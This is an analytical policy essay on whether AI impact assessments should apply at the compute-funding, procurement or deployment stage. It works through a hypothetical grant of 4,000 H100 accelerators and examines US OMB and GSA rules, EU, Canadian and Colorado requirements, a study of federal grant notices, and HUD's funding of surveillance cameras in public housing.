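# Should AI impact assessment apply to compute funding or only to deployment?

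## At which points between a compute grant and a deployed system could a review apply?

In an AI impact assessment, an organisation examines and documents, before making a decision, whom an AI system or programme may affect, how, and what the organisation will do about it. Governments can ask for one when they pay for compute (the processing power that trains and runs AI models), when they buy AI systems, and when their own offices put those systems to use. If the review takes place at the moment of payment, the funder can still refuse but knows little about what will follow. By deployment, when someone sets a system to work on real tasks, the effects are much easier to describe, but it is too late to change some of the choices behind them. Different people make many other decisions between these two points.

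### Assessment, evaluation, audit, licence

*Assessing AI Impact Assessments* (2023), a classroom study of three assessment instruments, defines an AI impact assessment broadly, as a structured process that helps stakeholders understand the implications of a proposed AI system. Many of the instruments are questionnaires, complete once someone has answered every question. The definition is hard to apply at the funding stage, because a ministry deciding whether to pay for a computer often has only a list of research fields and eligible applicants, with no proposed AI system to assess. An assessment at that stage has to examine a programme instead.

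A capability evaluation is narrower than an impact assessment. Testers run a model on tasks to find out what it can do. *Audit Cards* (2025) uses "evaluation" for the underlying tests of a model's capabilities, propensities or risks, which can take place before or after deployment. Testers cannot run them until the model exists. An impact assessment must also cover who will rely on the model and who will be affected by its mistakes, which the tests alone cannot show.

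*AI auditing* (2024) defines an audit as any independent assessment of an identified target against stated expectations, with accountability as the aim. The auditors may work for the same company as the builders if they are adequately separate from them. An applicant who fills in a questionnaire about its own project has therefore done an impact assessment, not an audit. *Prioritizing Policies for Furthering Responsible Artificial Intelligence in the United States* (2022) similarly describes impact assessment as setting out risks to stakeholders at the start of development, and an audit as an independent and generally more objective check. However, *The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 4)* (2021) describes a scheme in which one type of impact assessment takes place after launch. Under the definition above, such a study counts as an impact assessment only if it can still inform a decision,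 such as whether to extend or withdraw the system.

A licence is legal permission for an activity that would be unlawful without it. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) reports proposals to require a licence for access to large amounts of AI compute, along with objections that licensing could raise barriers to competition, centralise power or let the industry capture its regulator. An impact assessment does not itself permit or forbid anything. A regulator can require one before granting a licence, and a funder can require one but still fund the project after reading it. A licensing requirement can also cover a company that buys its own chips, whereas a funding condition (a duty accepted in return for public money or machine time) binds only recipients.

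### An example grant

In a hypothetical case, a ministry grants a university consortium 90 days' use of 4,000 accelerators, specialised chips for training AI models. The consortium wants to build a language model to summarise clinical notes and hopes that hospitals will adopt it.

Let the accelerators be H100s, a chip that Nvidia introduced in 2022. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists their peak speed as 989 trillion operations a second in the 16-bit number format BF16. No training run reaches the peak, because chips wait for data and for one another. Utilisation is the share of the peak that the run achieves, and here it is 40%. One arithmetic operation is a FLOP, and the total comes out as follows:

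- 4,000 accelerators × 90 days × 24 hours = 8.64 million accelerator-hours
- 8.64 million hours × 3,600 seconds = 3.11 × 10¹⁰ accelerator-seconds
- 3.11 × 10¹⁰ seconds × 989 × 10¹² operations a second = 3.08 × 10²⁵ FLOP at peak speed
- 3.08 × 10²⁵ × 0.40 = about 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) approximates training compute as six operations per active parameter per token (a word or fragment of a word). By that approximation, the grant could train a model with 100 billion active parameters on about 20 trillion tokens.

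The utilisation rate is the least certain number in the calculation. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) assumes 40% when it sizes the machines behind the largest training runs, but the *Beam Model Technical Report* gives a measured 21% in steady running, and 18% once restarts count, on newer chips. At 21% the example grant yields about 6.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly half the result at 40%. The two results fall on either side of 10²⁵ FLOP, the threshold at which the EU presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). So on the day of the award the ministry knows the accelerator-hours exactly, but the FLOP only to within a factor of about two. It also does not know whether the consortium will use the hours for one large run or fifty small ones.

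The price is just as uncertain. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* gives the median posted price of an H100 in November 2026 as $3.92 an hour on demand and $3.26 for capacity reserved in advance. At those rates, the 8.64 million hours would cost $33.9 million or $28.2 million, or roughly $30 million. The medians exclude negotiated contracts, which a customer for 4,000 chips would probably seek. Other measures are well above or below these medians. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gives an implied rate of $2.95 in late November, which would put the grant at $25.5 million.

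Reserved blocks from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, are at the top end, at $5.97 an hour according to the October 2026 update of IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025). That would bring the bill to $51.6 million. A worked example dated March 2025 in AWS's *Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks for ML pricing* comes to only $3.93 an hour for the same chip. Prices have risen beyond Amazon too. Observer's *Even Nvidia's Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang's Rubin Chips* (2026) reports that Nvidia's interim chief executive said in November 2026 that customers renewing multi-year rentals of Hopper chips, the family that includes the H100, had agreed to pay up to twice their original rate. A rule that required review above a dollar threshold would thus treat identical awards of machine time differently from one year to the next. A threshold in accelerator-hours would avoid that but would need revision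 whenever faster chips arrived.

### The chain of decisions

A review could apply before any compute grant is made, when a finance ministry proposes a sum for AI computing and a legislature votes on it. Every decision is still open at this point, including whether to spend the money at all. A reviewer could examine the purpose and scale of the spending, but nobody can say much yet about its effects on particular people.

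The science ministry then turns the sum into a funding programme by deciding who may apply, in which fields, for how much and on what terms. It can anticipate kinds of project, such as medical models, before it knows of any specific project. A review at this stage is attractive because the programme's terms apply to every later award. One assessment could cover the whole programme, and narrower assessments could then rely on it.

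Where the programme includes a new data centre, the ministry, the operator, the planning authority and the electricity network all have a say. At this point engineers can estimate the power demand, the water use and the number of chips quite well, but nobody can predict what software will run on the chips. The site, the cooling and the building are easy to change during planning but very expensive to change once built. A programme that hands out cloud credits skips this stage. Sastry and colleagues observe that credits are easier to administer immediately, because they need no new institution, but can reinforce the power of the largest cloud providers. A reviewer could examine that effect too, and should do so while the ministry is designing the programme.

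The next point is the allocation, when the computing centre or a committee of scientists awards a project a set amount of machine time. By then it has a named applicant, a research plan, a description of the data and a request for 4,000 accelerators. It can refuse, cut the request, add conditions or release the 90 days in instalments. However, the application is still a statement of intent. The consortium writes that its model will summarise clinical notes, but a language model that can do so can very likely draft many other kinds of text.

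The consortium makes most of the choices during the training run. Sastry and colleagues divide development into design, training and enhancement, of which training takes the most compute. The developers choose the dataset and model size before training starts, and during the run they can test intermediate versions, change the data or stop. The ministry has one blunt power during the run, which is to have the operator cut off access, and it loses that power on day 91.

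Once a model is trained, testers can run capability evaluations to measure much of what reviewers previously had to guess. The developers can respond with further training, add safeguards or shelve the model. Enhancing a model typically takes much less compute than the main training run, so fixing a fault found late may take little compute. It also means that someone can later give the model a new, unwanted capability on hardware the ministry didn't fund.

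Internal use tends to begin without a clear decision. Researchers in the consortium start using the model in their own work, and its managers learn how it behaves on real tasks with users they can identify. The managers can restrict the model's permissions or withdraw it the same day. No buyer is involved, and the ministry may not hear about this use unless the grant requires a report.

Release is also the developer's choice, and its form determines how much control the developer keeps. If the consortium keeps the model on its own servers and lets others send it requests, it can keep correcting the model or shut it down. If it publishes the trained parameters, which makes the model open-weight, anyone can run and modify a copy, and the consortium cannot recall the copies. By the time of release, the test results are available, but most of the eventual users are still unknown, especially if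 the model is open-weight.

At the point of purchase, the hospital's buying office knows how the system will be used. It can name the wards and patients, read the supplier's documentation, insist on contract terms or choose a rival product. But it has almost no influence over the training data, which the consortium chose long before.

At deployment, the hospital's management decides which staff may use the summaries and how much they may rely on them. Errors show up in local records, and patients can complain. Management can change the settings, require a clinician to check each summary, or take the system out of service.

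Deployment also needs compute. Sastry and colleagues wrote in 2024 that most AI compute went to inference, the running of trained models, even though a single training run takes far more compute than producing a single answer. If the ministry had given its 8.64 million hours to the hospital for inference, the grant would have supported a deployment with no training run in between.

### What a funder gives and what it can hold back

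Compute funding comes in several legal forms, and they leave the funder with unequal power once the award is made.

| Form | What the recipient gets | What the funder can still hold back |
|---|---|---|
| Grant | Money for chips, cloud bills or staff | Later instalments; past ones if the terms provide for repayment |
| Machine time | Hours on a shared public computer | Every hour not yet used |
| Cloud credit | A balance to spend with a commercial provider | The unspent balance, if the contract with the provider allows it |
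| Loan | Money that the recipient must repay, often on easy terms | Later drawdowns; early repayment after a breach |
| Guarantee | The state's promise to repay a lender if the borrower fails | Very little once the lender has paid out |
| Tax relief | A lower tax bill, for example on data-centre equipment | Relief for future years |
| Equity | Money in exchange for shares | Further investment; the state may also have a vote as shareholder |

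Machine time gives the closest control, because the operator can suspend an account in the middle of a run. Guarantees and tax relief are also harder to review, because they often support a company or a building, and the authority that grants them may never see a description of any model.

### Trigger, subject and withheld benefit

A review can "attach" to compute funding in three ways. The award may be the trigger that makes a review due, the subject that the reviewer examines, or the benefit that the funder withholds if the review goes badly. In a single review, these three can belong to different stages of a project. When the consortium applies for its 4,000 accelerators, the application can trigger a review of the model's later use in hospitals, with the machine time as the benefit at stake. When a hospital wants to buy the finished model, the purchase can trigger a review of the training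 data, with the contract as the benefit.

A poor match between them can make a review ineffective. If only deployment triggers a review, the reviewer might discover too late that the consortium trained on patient records without permission. The hospital could still decline to sign, but the ministry would have nothing left to refuse because the 90 days would be over, unless the award said that such a finding would count against the consortium's next application.

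People who argue about reviewing compute are sometimes arguing about different things, such as what triggers a review, what it examines, or what funding depends on it. Someone who objects that nobody can foresee a model's uses from a grant application is objecting to what the review would examine, and might accept a narrow review of data, security and electricity when the grant is awarded. Someone who wants funders involved because they control the money is concerned with what funding depends on the review. A deployment review might satisfy that person if the grant terms require it and the ministry withholds the last instalment until it is done.

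## Which reviews apply when AI is bought or put to use?

Several governments already require an impact assessment before an office or company uses AI to make serious decisions about people. In each case, the use triggers the assessment, which examines the effects of that use. The requirements differ mainly in who checks the assessment and what happens if nobody writes one.

### The US federal rule

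*Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), or M-25-21, is a memorandum to all executive agencies from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House's budget office. Most of its duties apply to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. Such a use still counts as high-impact if a human checks the output. OMB also lists 15 categories it presumes are high-impact, including traffic control, medical diagnosis, crime forecasts and decisions on federal benefits. An official who thinks a use in one of these categories is harmless must explain why in writing to the agency's chief AI officer, and the agency must publish a summary.

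Whether a use counts as high-impact depends largely on the words "principal basis". Suppose the hospital in the example grant belongs to the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) and buys the consortium's model to summarise clinical notes. If doctors choose treatments from the summaries, the use is very likely high-impact. If they read the full notes anyway and use the summaries only to find their place, the hospital could argue that the use is not high-impact. The model and the patients are the same in both cases, and a committee awarding machine time two years earlier could not have known how doctors would use the summaries.

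For a high-impact use, OMB requires seven practices. The agency must test the system before deployment, complete an impact assessment, monitor the system afterwards, train its operators, provide human oversight, offer affected people a human review or appeal where appropriate, and take feedback from users and the public. The assessment must be ready before deployment, and the agency must update it over the system's life. It has to cover:

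- the purpose and expected benefit, compared with how the agency works now
- the data behind the system, including its training data, and whether they suit the purpose
- possible effects on privacy, civil rights and civil liberties, and plans to reduce them
- when the agency will reassess, including after a significant modification
- costs and expected savings
- the comments of an independent reviewer
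- the signature of the official who accepts the risk

The reviewer works for the same agency but must not have taken part in the development. The reviewer's comments go into the file and to the official who signs, but that official can accept the risk despite any objections. OMB does not require agencies to publish the assessments, so outsiders must mostly rely on the agencies' public inventories of AI uses.

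If a high-impact use of AI does not meet the minimum practices, the agency must safely discontinue it. OMB sets no fine and notes that the memorandum creates no rights for the public.

Small, short pilots are exempt from the practices as long as the chief AI officer certifies them, people can opt out where possible, and the agency still follows the practices where practicable. The chief AI officer can also waive a practice that would increase risk overall or seriously obstruct critical operations, but must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days and recertify it every year. The memorandum does not cover national security systems or most use of AI in basic or applied research.

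Compute plays little part in these reviews. OMB tells agencies to give their AI projects adequate computing infrastructure, including high-performance machines for training and inference, and to favour models that need less compute where possible. Neither instruction triggers an assessment. The memorandum covers AI that agencies develop, use or acquire, or that others develop for them, so it does not cover models that grant recipients build for their own purposes.

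### What agencies had done by April 2026

OMB gave agencies 365 days to document the practices, so the deadline fell on 3 April 2026. For FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, reporters at the government-technology news site contacted 28 agencies and looked at their published inventories. They found the following:

| Agency | High-impact uses | What the agency had done |
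|---|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | 90 deployed | Filled in all nine compliance fields for the 90; moved four other uses back to pre-deployment or retired them |
| Labor | 1 | Reported every practice in place; paused or ended uses that fell short |
| NASA | 1 | Reported proper guardrails, though its inventory showed unfinished monitoring protocols and no completed independent review |
| State | 2, plus 1 retired | Met some requirements; gave no information on an appeal process for either remaining use |
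| Environmental Protection Agency | 1 deployed | Had not yet met every requirement; reclassified a records system as not high-impact |
| Energy | None deployed after reclassification | Reclassified two Copilot tools at Oak Ridge National Laboratory as not high-impact |
| General Services Administration | Unknown | Published an inventory that does not sort uses by risk; reported no terminations |
| National Science Foundation, Nuclear Regulatory Commission, Small Business Administration | None identified | Had nothing to report |
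| Transportation, Commerce, Health and Human Services, Justice, Homeland Security | No updated inventory | Had posted no update by the time of the article |

The VA had by far the most uses to assess, with 90, including tools that help staff review colonoscopies and breast exams. The completed fields show that officials answered the questions, but they can't show how good the tests were. For any system already in a clinic in April 2025, the assessment came after deployment.

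The four uses that left the deployed category no longer had to meet the requirements. FedScoop does not report why the VA moved them. The VA may have been following OMB's rules, which require an agency to stop a non-compliant use and to assess a system sent back for more work before it returns to use. The projects might also have been ending anyway, and the inventory entry would look much the same in either case.

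The episode shows that an agency can meet a duty that depends on deployment status either by carrying out the required practices or by changing the status. If a system goes back to pre-deployment, the review is only postponed. If it is retired, the review may never happen, even if the system influenced decisions about patients for years. Retiring an unassessed system keeps it from affecting anyone else, but it is a poor result if the aim is to learn what the system did, because nobody has to record that.

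A reclassified system, by contrast, can stay in use. Copilot, the Microsoft assistant that the Energy Department reclassified, is a general-purpose tool, and an agency can hardly list in advance everything its staff will do with it. The inventory doesn't settle whether "not high-impact" was the right label, because that depends on what staff actually did with the tool. The Energy Department also had one of the few waivers in use. It waived the independent review of a document-search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory, although the department had classed that tool as not high-impact.

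The missing inventories are harder to excuse. Homeland Security agents use an app called Mobile Fortify to photograph people and check the images against biometric records. A partial government shutdown had limited the department's operations for more than 50 days, but Darrell West of the Brookings Institution told FedScoop that this was no excuse because everyone knew the deadline was coming. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology pointed out that agencies had been working on similar practices since March 2024, under the previous administration's memorandum.

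### The EU, Canada and Colorado

Article 27 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires certain deployers, meaning organisations that use an AI system, to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment. The requirement applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI to judge creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. They must do the assessment before they first use a high-risk system, a category that covers listed uses in fields such as policing, education and welfare. Critical infrastructure is exempt from this requirement.

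The deployer has to describe how it will use the system, for how long and how often, which groups of people the system may affect, and how it could harm them. It must also explain how people will oversee the system and what it will do if something goes wrong, including how people can complain. In similar cases, the deployer can rely on an earlier assessment or on one the system's provider has already made.

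As under the US rule, the organisation using the system writes the assessment. But it must also notify a national market surveillance authority of the results, so someone outside the organisation at least receives them. The penalties are less clear, because the Act's list of fines for deployers cites their general duties under Article 26 but not the assessment duty in Article 27, which leaves the penalty to national law. None of this applies yet. The 2026 amendments, known as the Digital Omnibus, moved the start date for these uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

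In Canada, the Treasury Board's Directive on Automated Decision-Making requires federal departments to complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment before putting an automated decision system into production. The assessment is a questionnaire about the project, the algorithm, the data, the type of decision and its likely effects. The answers produce a score, which is reduced if the department has taken enough mitigation measures. The final score places the system at one of four levels, ranging from Level I, where the effects are small, brief and reversible, to Level IV, where they are severe and permanent.

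The level determines what the department must do next. It must arrange a peer review for any system at Level II or above. A human must make the final decision at Levels III and IV, and a Level IV system also needs the Treasury Board's approval. The department must publish its results on the government's open data portal, which goes further than OMB's rule. The Treasury Board enforces the directive through its ordinary management powers over departments, not through fines.

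The Canadian government also advises departments to complete the questionnaire twice, at the start of the design phase and again just before production. The first round is the earliest of these reviews, and a department could still change the design in response. However, the questions are about a planned decision, so the questionnaire would be of little use for assessing a grant of computing time for a general-purpose model.

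Colorado tried to extend the duty to private companies in general. Senate Bill 24-205, as the legislature passed it in 2024, required companies that use high-risk AI in decisions about matters such as jobs, housing, loans or health care to complete an impact assessment every year, and again within 90 days of a substantial modification. The assessment had to analyse the risk of algorithmic discrimination, and the company could write it or hire someone else to. The state's attorney general could demand to see it and had sole power to enforce the law, which treated violations as deceptive trade practices. In 2025 the legislature postponed the law's start from February to 30 June 2026. A company's present duties also depend on any changes lawmakers have made since then.

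### Purchase as an earlier checkpoint

Suppliers have good reason to answer a buyer's questions before the sale closes. OMB's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), or M-25-22, came out on the same day as M-25-21. It applies to contracts from solicitations issued on or after 30 September 2025, 180 days after its release, and to extensions of older contracts after that date.

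The review starts before the agency picks a supplier. A team from across the agency lists potential risks and foreseeable uses, and makes an initial judgement about whether any use is likely to be high-impact. If so, the agency must say so in the solicitation when practicable, and tell bidders what documentation it will want. OMB gives the example of asking for enough descriptive information to complete the impact assessment. The agency then tests the products on offer as far as it can, and should look for new risks before it chooses one.

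The contract has to let the agency monitor the system regularly and evaluate it independently. OMB wants agencies to run those evaluations on data that the vendor cannot see and that resemble the data in actual use. It also suggests they consider requiring vendors to give notice before adding new AI features.

M-25-21 calls for the VA hospital to summarise the training data, but only the consortium knows what those data were. Before signing the deal, the hospital can make disclosure a condition. Afterwards, it may have to test the model by querying it and examining the answers, which M-25-21 allows when an agency cannot see a system's code and data.

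M-25-22 refers to M-25-21 for the meaning of high-impact AI, but describes it as AI whose output is "the primary basis" for a decision. M-25-21's wording is "a principal basis", which is broader because a decision can have several principal bases but only one primary basis. M-25-21's wording should govern, but a contracting officer who reads only the purchasing memorandum might apply too narrow a test.

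M-25-22 does not cover common commercial products with embedded AI, such as a word processor that corrects spelling. It also generally does not cover AI that an agency acquires for research, unless the research is meant to produce applications for that agency. So even when an agency buys AI, federal policy requires the least review of the research projects that are most likely to need large amounts of compute.

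### The GSA clause

The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges contracts for much of the federal government, spent most of 2026 writing standard terms for AI purchases. Its March draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), covered all kinds of AI contracts. It banned foreign AI systems and gave the government a licence to use the purchased system for any lawful purpose. It also barred systems from refusing requests because of the supplier's discretionary policies.

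GSA narrowed the clause in June. *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026) describes a draft that applied only where a large language model would process government data, but imposed duties on developers, operators and integrators throughout the supply chain. The Professional Services Council (PSC, 2026), which represents government contractors, welcomed the narrower licence and a risk-based approach to foreign ownership. It still objected that developers of open-weight models could not carry out the duties the draft passed down to them.

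Larger companies made related complaints. Will (2026) reports in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* that Palantir asked GSA to withdraw the rule, partly because it would hold a platform provider responsible for models it does not control. Nvidia objected because the publisher of an open model may never see any government data.

GSA issued the final version on 28 September, according to Legal 500's *GSA’s New AI Contracting Clause* (2026). It did so as a "class deviation", a departure from its own published regulations that works as policy until GSA withdraws it or completes a formal rulemaking. MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect* confirms that the clause took effect on 19 October for new GSA solicitations, and that contracting officers may add it to existing contracts. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for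 new contracts*, sets out many of the changes. The main differences between March and the final text are these:

| Subject | March draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | Contracts for AI capabilities in general | Purchases in which a language model is a material feature and handles government data; generally not a contractor's internal use |
| Foreign systems | Banned | Contractors must maximise use of US systems and disclose changes made for foreign governments |
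| Political neutrality | "Unbiased AI principles", with a ban on encoding partisan judgements | "Reasonable efforts" towards accuracy and objectivity |
| Suppliers behind the contractor | Contractor answers for their compliance | Contractor uses best efforts to vet them; duties pass down only to subcontractors that handle government data |
| Suspension | Until the contractor fixes performance problems | At any time |
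| Decommissioning costs after termination for cause | Reasonable costs, with no cap | At most 25% of the affected order |

Most of the final clause covers data protection. It sets out who owns the data, where contractors may store it and when they must delete it. It also bars contractors from training models on government data without permission. These provisions don't require anyone to ask how a decision made with the system will affect a benefit claimant or a patient.

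One part does concern the model's behavior: the government reserves the right to run automated tests for bias, truthfulness, safety and "unsolicited ideological content". This lets an agency evaluate the model, in the sense used earlier, but does not require it to. The provision is also rather vague. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, quoted in *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause* (Will, 2026), supports testing for bias but worries that "ideological" could mean whatever an official wants it to mean.

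The clause can still support an impact assessment. The March draft required contractors to hand over, on request, existing documentation that would help an agency complete the assessment under M-25-21. Under M-25-22, agencies are to ask for such information whatever the GSA clause contains. The final clause also gives a contractor seven days to report a material change that significantly increases bias, weakens safety guardrails or degrades performance. M-25-21 requires reassessment after a significant modification, so the hospital could learn from such a report that its assessment is out of date.

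How much a buyer can find out about a model's training depends on who is in the contract. If the consortium sells its model directly to the hospital, the hospital can negotiate for information about the training data. If the consortium publishes the model's parameters and another company hosts a copy for the hospital, the consortium never handles government data, and the clause passes no duties down to it. The hosting company can answer questions about its servers and its own tests, but it may know no more than the hospital does about those 90 days of training.

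## What do public funders of AI and compute ask of recipients?

If the US Department of Veterans Affairs buys the consortium's model for one of its own hospitals, it may have to assess the effects on patients before anyone uses the model. If a county hospital buys the same model with a grant from another federal agency, federal AI policy requires no such assessment, though the agency could make one a condition of the grant. Bateyko and Levy (2025), in *One Bad NOFO?*, searched 16 years of American funding notices for conditions on AI and found them in nine programmes.

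### What 40,514 funding notices contain

US agencies choose who receives "discretionary" grants, and they committed more than $239.5 billion to them in 2024. They advertise each programme in a notice of funding opportunity (NOFO), which describes the purpose of the money, who may apply, how reviewers will score applications and what recipients may not do. The notice matters because agencies can rarely add rules once funding has begun. They can recover money from recipients who stray from the stated goals, but they seldom do.

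Bateyko and Levy collected notices from Grants.gov, the government's central listing, in three rounds between September 2023 and January 2025. They started with 80,246 records and kept only discretionary grants from 2009 to 2024, leaving out the defence and intelligence agencies. They could match 40,514 of these records to a complete notice. A search for 13 terms from OMB's definitions of AI, such as "machine learning" and "foundation model", produced 633 matches. They then read the matches and threw out those where the term appeared only in boilerplate or referred to someone else's AI. That left 407 notices, about 1% of the total, which they sorted by what the agency wanted from AI:

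| What the agency wanted | Notices |
|---|---|
| Research on AI or its applications | 124 |
| AI as a suggested tool for some other goal | 109 |
| Education and careers in AI | 108 |
| An AI tool, or its use, as a main outcome | 60 |
| Partnerships with AI businesses | 6 |

The 109 suggestions are the hardest for a funder to track, because the recipient decides whether to use AI at all. The Centers for Disease Control suggested machine learning for identifying spina bifida, and the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) suggested it for identifying tenants at risk of eviction. Bateyko and Levy also found that the notices sometimes mention AI when summaries and spending records do not, so official figures probably understate how much AI the government pays for.

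In 25 of the 407 notices, the setting resembled one of OMB's high-impact categories. Through a 2016 programme, the National Institute of Justice (NIJ), the Justice Department's research branch, sought AI to predict which people on probation or parole might reoffend. A programme of the US aid agency, USAID, aimed to find people at higher risk of HIV from patterns in their social networks. Bateyko and Levy don't call these uses high-impact, because a notice can't show how much weight anyone will give to a prediction.

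The nine programmes with conditions either asked for information or restricted the use of AI. The Energy Department asked applicants to describe their AI methods and name the people responsible. The Department of Health and Human Services asked its applicants to show familiarity with principles of safe and responsible AI. In 2018 the National Institute of Justice required developers of tools against human trafficking to hand over their prototypes for an outside audit. The Library of Congress barred recipients from producing educational materials with generative AI but allowed spellcheckers. In a programme on water pollution, the Environmental Protection Agency would not fund "black box concepts" such as machine learning. One State Department programme excluded AI projects partly because the department had no expert to evaluate them.

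An audit of a prototype could inform an impact assessment, but an applicant can meet most of these conditions without considering who might be harmed. In January 2025, just after the study period, the NIJ asked for something closer to an impact assessment. Its call for proposals to evaluate AI in criminal justice required applicants to identify the safety and rights risks of the AI in their own studies. The wording drew on OMB's rules for agencies' own AI, so a funder can evidently turn those rules into a question for grant applicants.

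Nine is probably an undercount for the whole government. Agencies don't have to upload the full notice to Grants.gov, and many post only a link. The National Science Foundation (NSF) and the National Institutes of Health, two of the main funders of research, are missing from the data. The search terms also miss older labels such as "big data". Bateyko and Levy counted a condition only if the agency tied it to AI, so a general rule on data management would not appear in their results even though it would bind an AI project.

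The ratio of nine to 407 also somewhat overstates the gap, because many of the notices are for courses and apprenticeships, where there may be no system to assess. It is harder to excuse the lack of conditions in the 25 notices that involve policing, schooling and health.

### Why the federal rules leave out grants

The difference between buying and funding is deliberate. As director of OMB, Young (2024) issued M-24-10, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*, the predecessor of today's federal rules. It likewise covered only agencies' own AI. During the consultation, a few commenters asked OMB to attach conditions to federal funding so that its risk management rules would also apply to state and local governments running federally funded programmes.

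In its reply to the comments, *Guidance on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use* (2024), OMB declined to cover federal financial assistance because the underlying laws and executive order concern agencies' own use of AI. It only encouraged agencies to consider the same practices when choosing award criteria. Few seem to have done so. Bateyko and Levy read 22 agencies' plans for complying with M-24-10 and found two mentions of grants, both cursory.

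The legal argument explains OMB's choice but doesn't show that grant conditions were impossible. Bateyko and Levy point out that the same executive order led to risk controls on funding for biology research.

Some commenters also wanted agencies to assess environmental effects, particularly when they use or benefit from large amounts of computing power for training. In response, OMB instead encouraged agencies to consider the environmental impact of computationally intensive AI services when buying them.

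M-25-21 replaced M-24-10 in April 2025 and, as Bateyko and Levy confirm, also leaves out grant programmes. A federal prison that buys software to predict reoffending must assess it as a high-impact use. But if the Justice Department gives a state money to buy the same software for its prisons, OMB's rules require no assessment, although the prisoners face much the same risk.

An agency can sometimes choose between the two forms of payment. Bateyko and Levy cite earlier legal work on agencies that avoided oversight by classifying spending as the wrong type, and note that research and development doesn't clearly belong to either type. Courts can correct a misclassification, but only if someone who has suffered a legal injury sues.

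### Security cameras in public housing

HUD gives local housing authorities grants for safety and security equipment in public housing. *Eyes on the poor*, a Washington Post investigation (MacMillan, 2023), found that authorities were using cameras bought with this money to punish and evict residents, sometimes for minor rule violations. According to a summary by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, the Post identified 41 authorities that had bought cameras through the programme, 11 of which said their technology included facial recognition.

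According to Multifamily Dive, a trade publication, the same investigation covered 13 cities with the technology. Seven did not intend to use it. The other six planned to use it to watch for banned people, help with police investigations or, in Cincinnati, search for lease violations.

HUD said it had never meant the grants to be used to punish and evict residents. But its spokesperson conceded that this use "is not a violation of the grant terms", as PetaPixel's *‘Big Brother’ is Using Advanced Camera Tech and AI* (2023) reports. The terms banned neither facial recognition nor the use of the cameras for other purposes, so HUD had no breach to act on. By then the housing authorities had spent the money and installed the cameras.

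HUD changed the terms for later recipients in a notice of 21 April 2023, which excluded automated surveillance and facial recognition from the approved uses of the grants. The grants could still pay for ordinary cameras, fencing, lights, locks and alarms. HUD made the change after the Post presented it with evidence, according to Techdirt's *Public Housing Contractors Are Using Federal Money To Inflict Biometric Surveillance Misery*. The ban did not apply to cameras that authorities already had. House Financial Services Committee Democrats (2023) wrote to HUD in May to ask for better protection of residents, but HUD has not required authorities to remove existing systems, as The Habitat Group notes.

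The new condition limits what equipment the grant can buy, but managers can still catch tenants breaking rules by watching ordinary footage. In September, a week after HUD awarded another $10 million to 56 housing authorities, Monocchio (2023), a senior official in HUD's public housing office, wrote to housing authorities about this practice. He said they should use surveillance only to identify threats to residents' safety, and should not end tenancies over minor offences. He presented this as the department's position and did not threaten a penalty.

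The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, later recommended that HUD give more specific written direction on facial recognition. HUD officials had no plans to do so, citing housing authorities' autonomy, according to FedScoop's *Public housing reps want HUD guidance on facial recognition, GAO says*. In 2024 HUD had acknowledged that it kept no list of the authorities using the technology. GAO interviewed ten housing authorities, which would have to apply any rule, and most were unsure how to obtain tenants' consent, though ten is too few to generalise from.

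HUD could have learned much of this before the award by asking what the cameras could do, who would watch the footage and whether managers would use it against tenants. A housing authority knows its buildings and residents, and can look up what a camera does before ordering it. The university consortium could answer similar questions about its training data, but would have to guess many of the answers about future hospitals.

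### Five kinds of condition on public compute

Programmes that give out machine time do have entry conditions, some of them demanding. Most serve other purposes than an impact assessment.

| Condition | What the funder wants to know | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific merit | Is the research sound, and does it need this much machine time? | Expert review of a research proposal |
| Security | Who can get at the hardware, the data and the results? | A security plan for a new data centre |
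| Sovereignty | Who controls the machine, and where do the data stay? | Canada's rules on ownership and control |
| Research ethics | Does the project treat participants and their data properly? | The ethics self-assessment for EU research grants |
| Impact assessment | Whom could the resulting system affect, how, and what will the applicant do about it? | The NIJ's question of January 2025 comes close |

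Research ethics review is the easiest of these to mistake for an impact assessment. Under US federal regulations, boards that review research on human subjects should not count the long-range effects of applying the knowledge gained among the risks they weigh. Such a board could examine whether the consortium had permission to train on patients' notes, but would not consider how a wrong summary might affect a patient three years later.

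### The American programmes

The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) is meant to give American researchers and students computing power they could not otherwise afford. NSF opened it as a pilot in January 2024, with time on federal supercomputers and contributions from technology companies. Applicants submit a short proposal, and reviewers mainly consider whether the project fits the call, is feasible and needs the resources.

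The first call was for work on safe, secure and trustworthy AI, but restricting the topic does not make applicants examine the risks of their own projects. For example, a team looking for new ways around a model's safeguards could qualify, and its results could help attackers as well as defenders.

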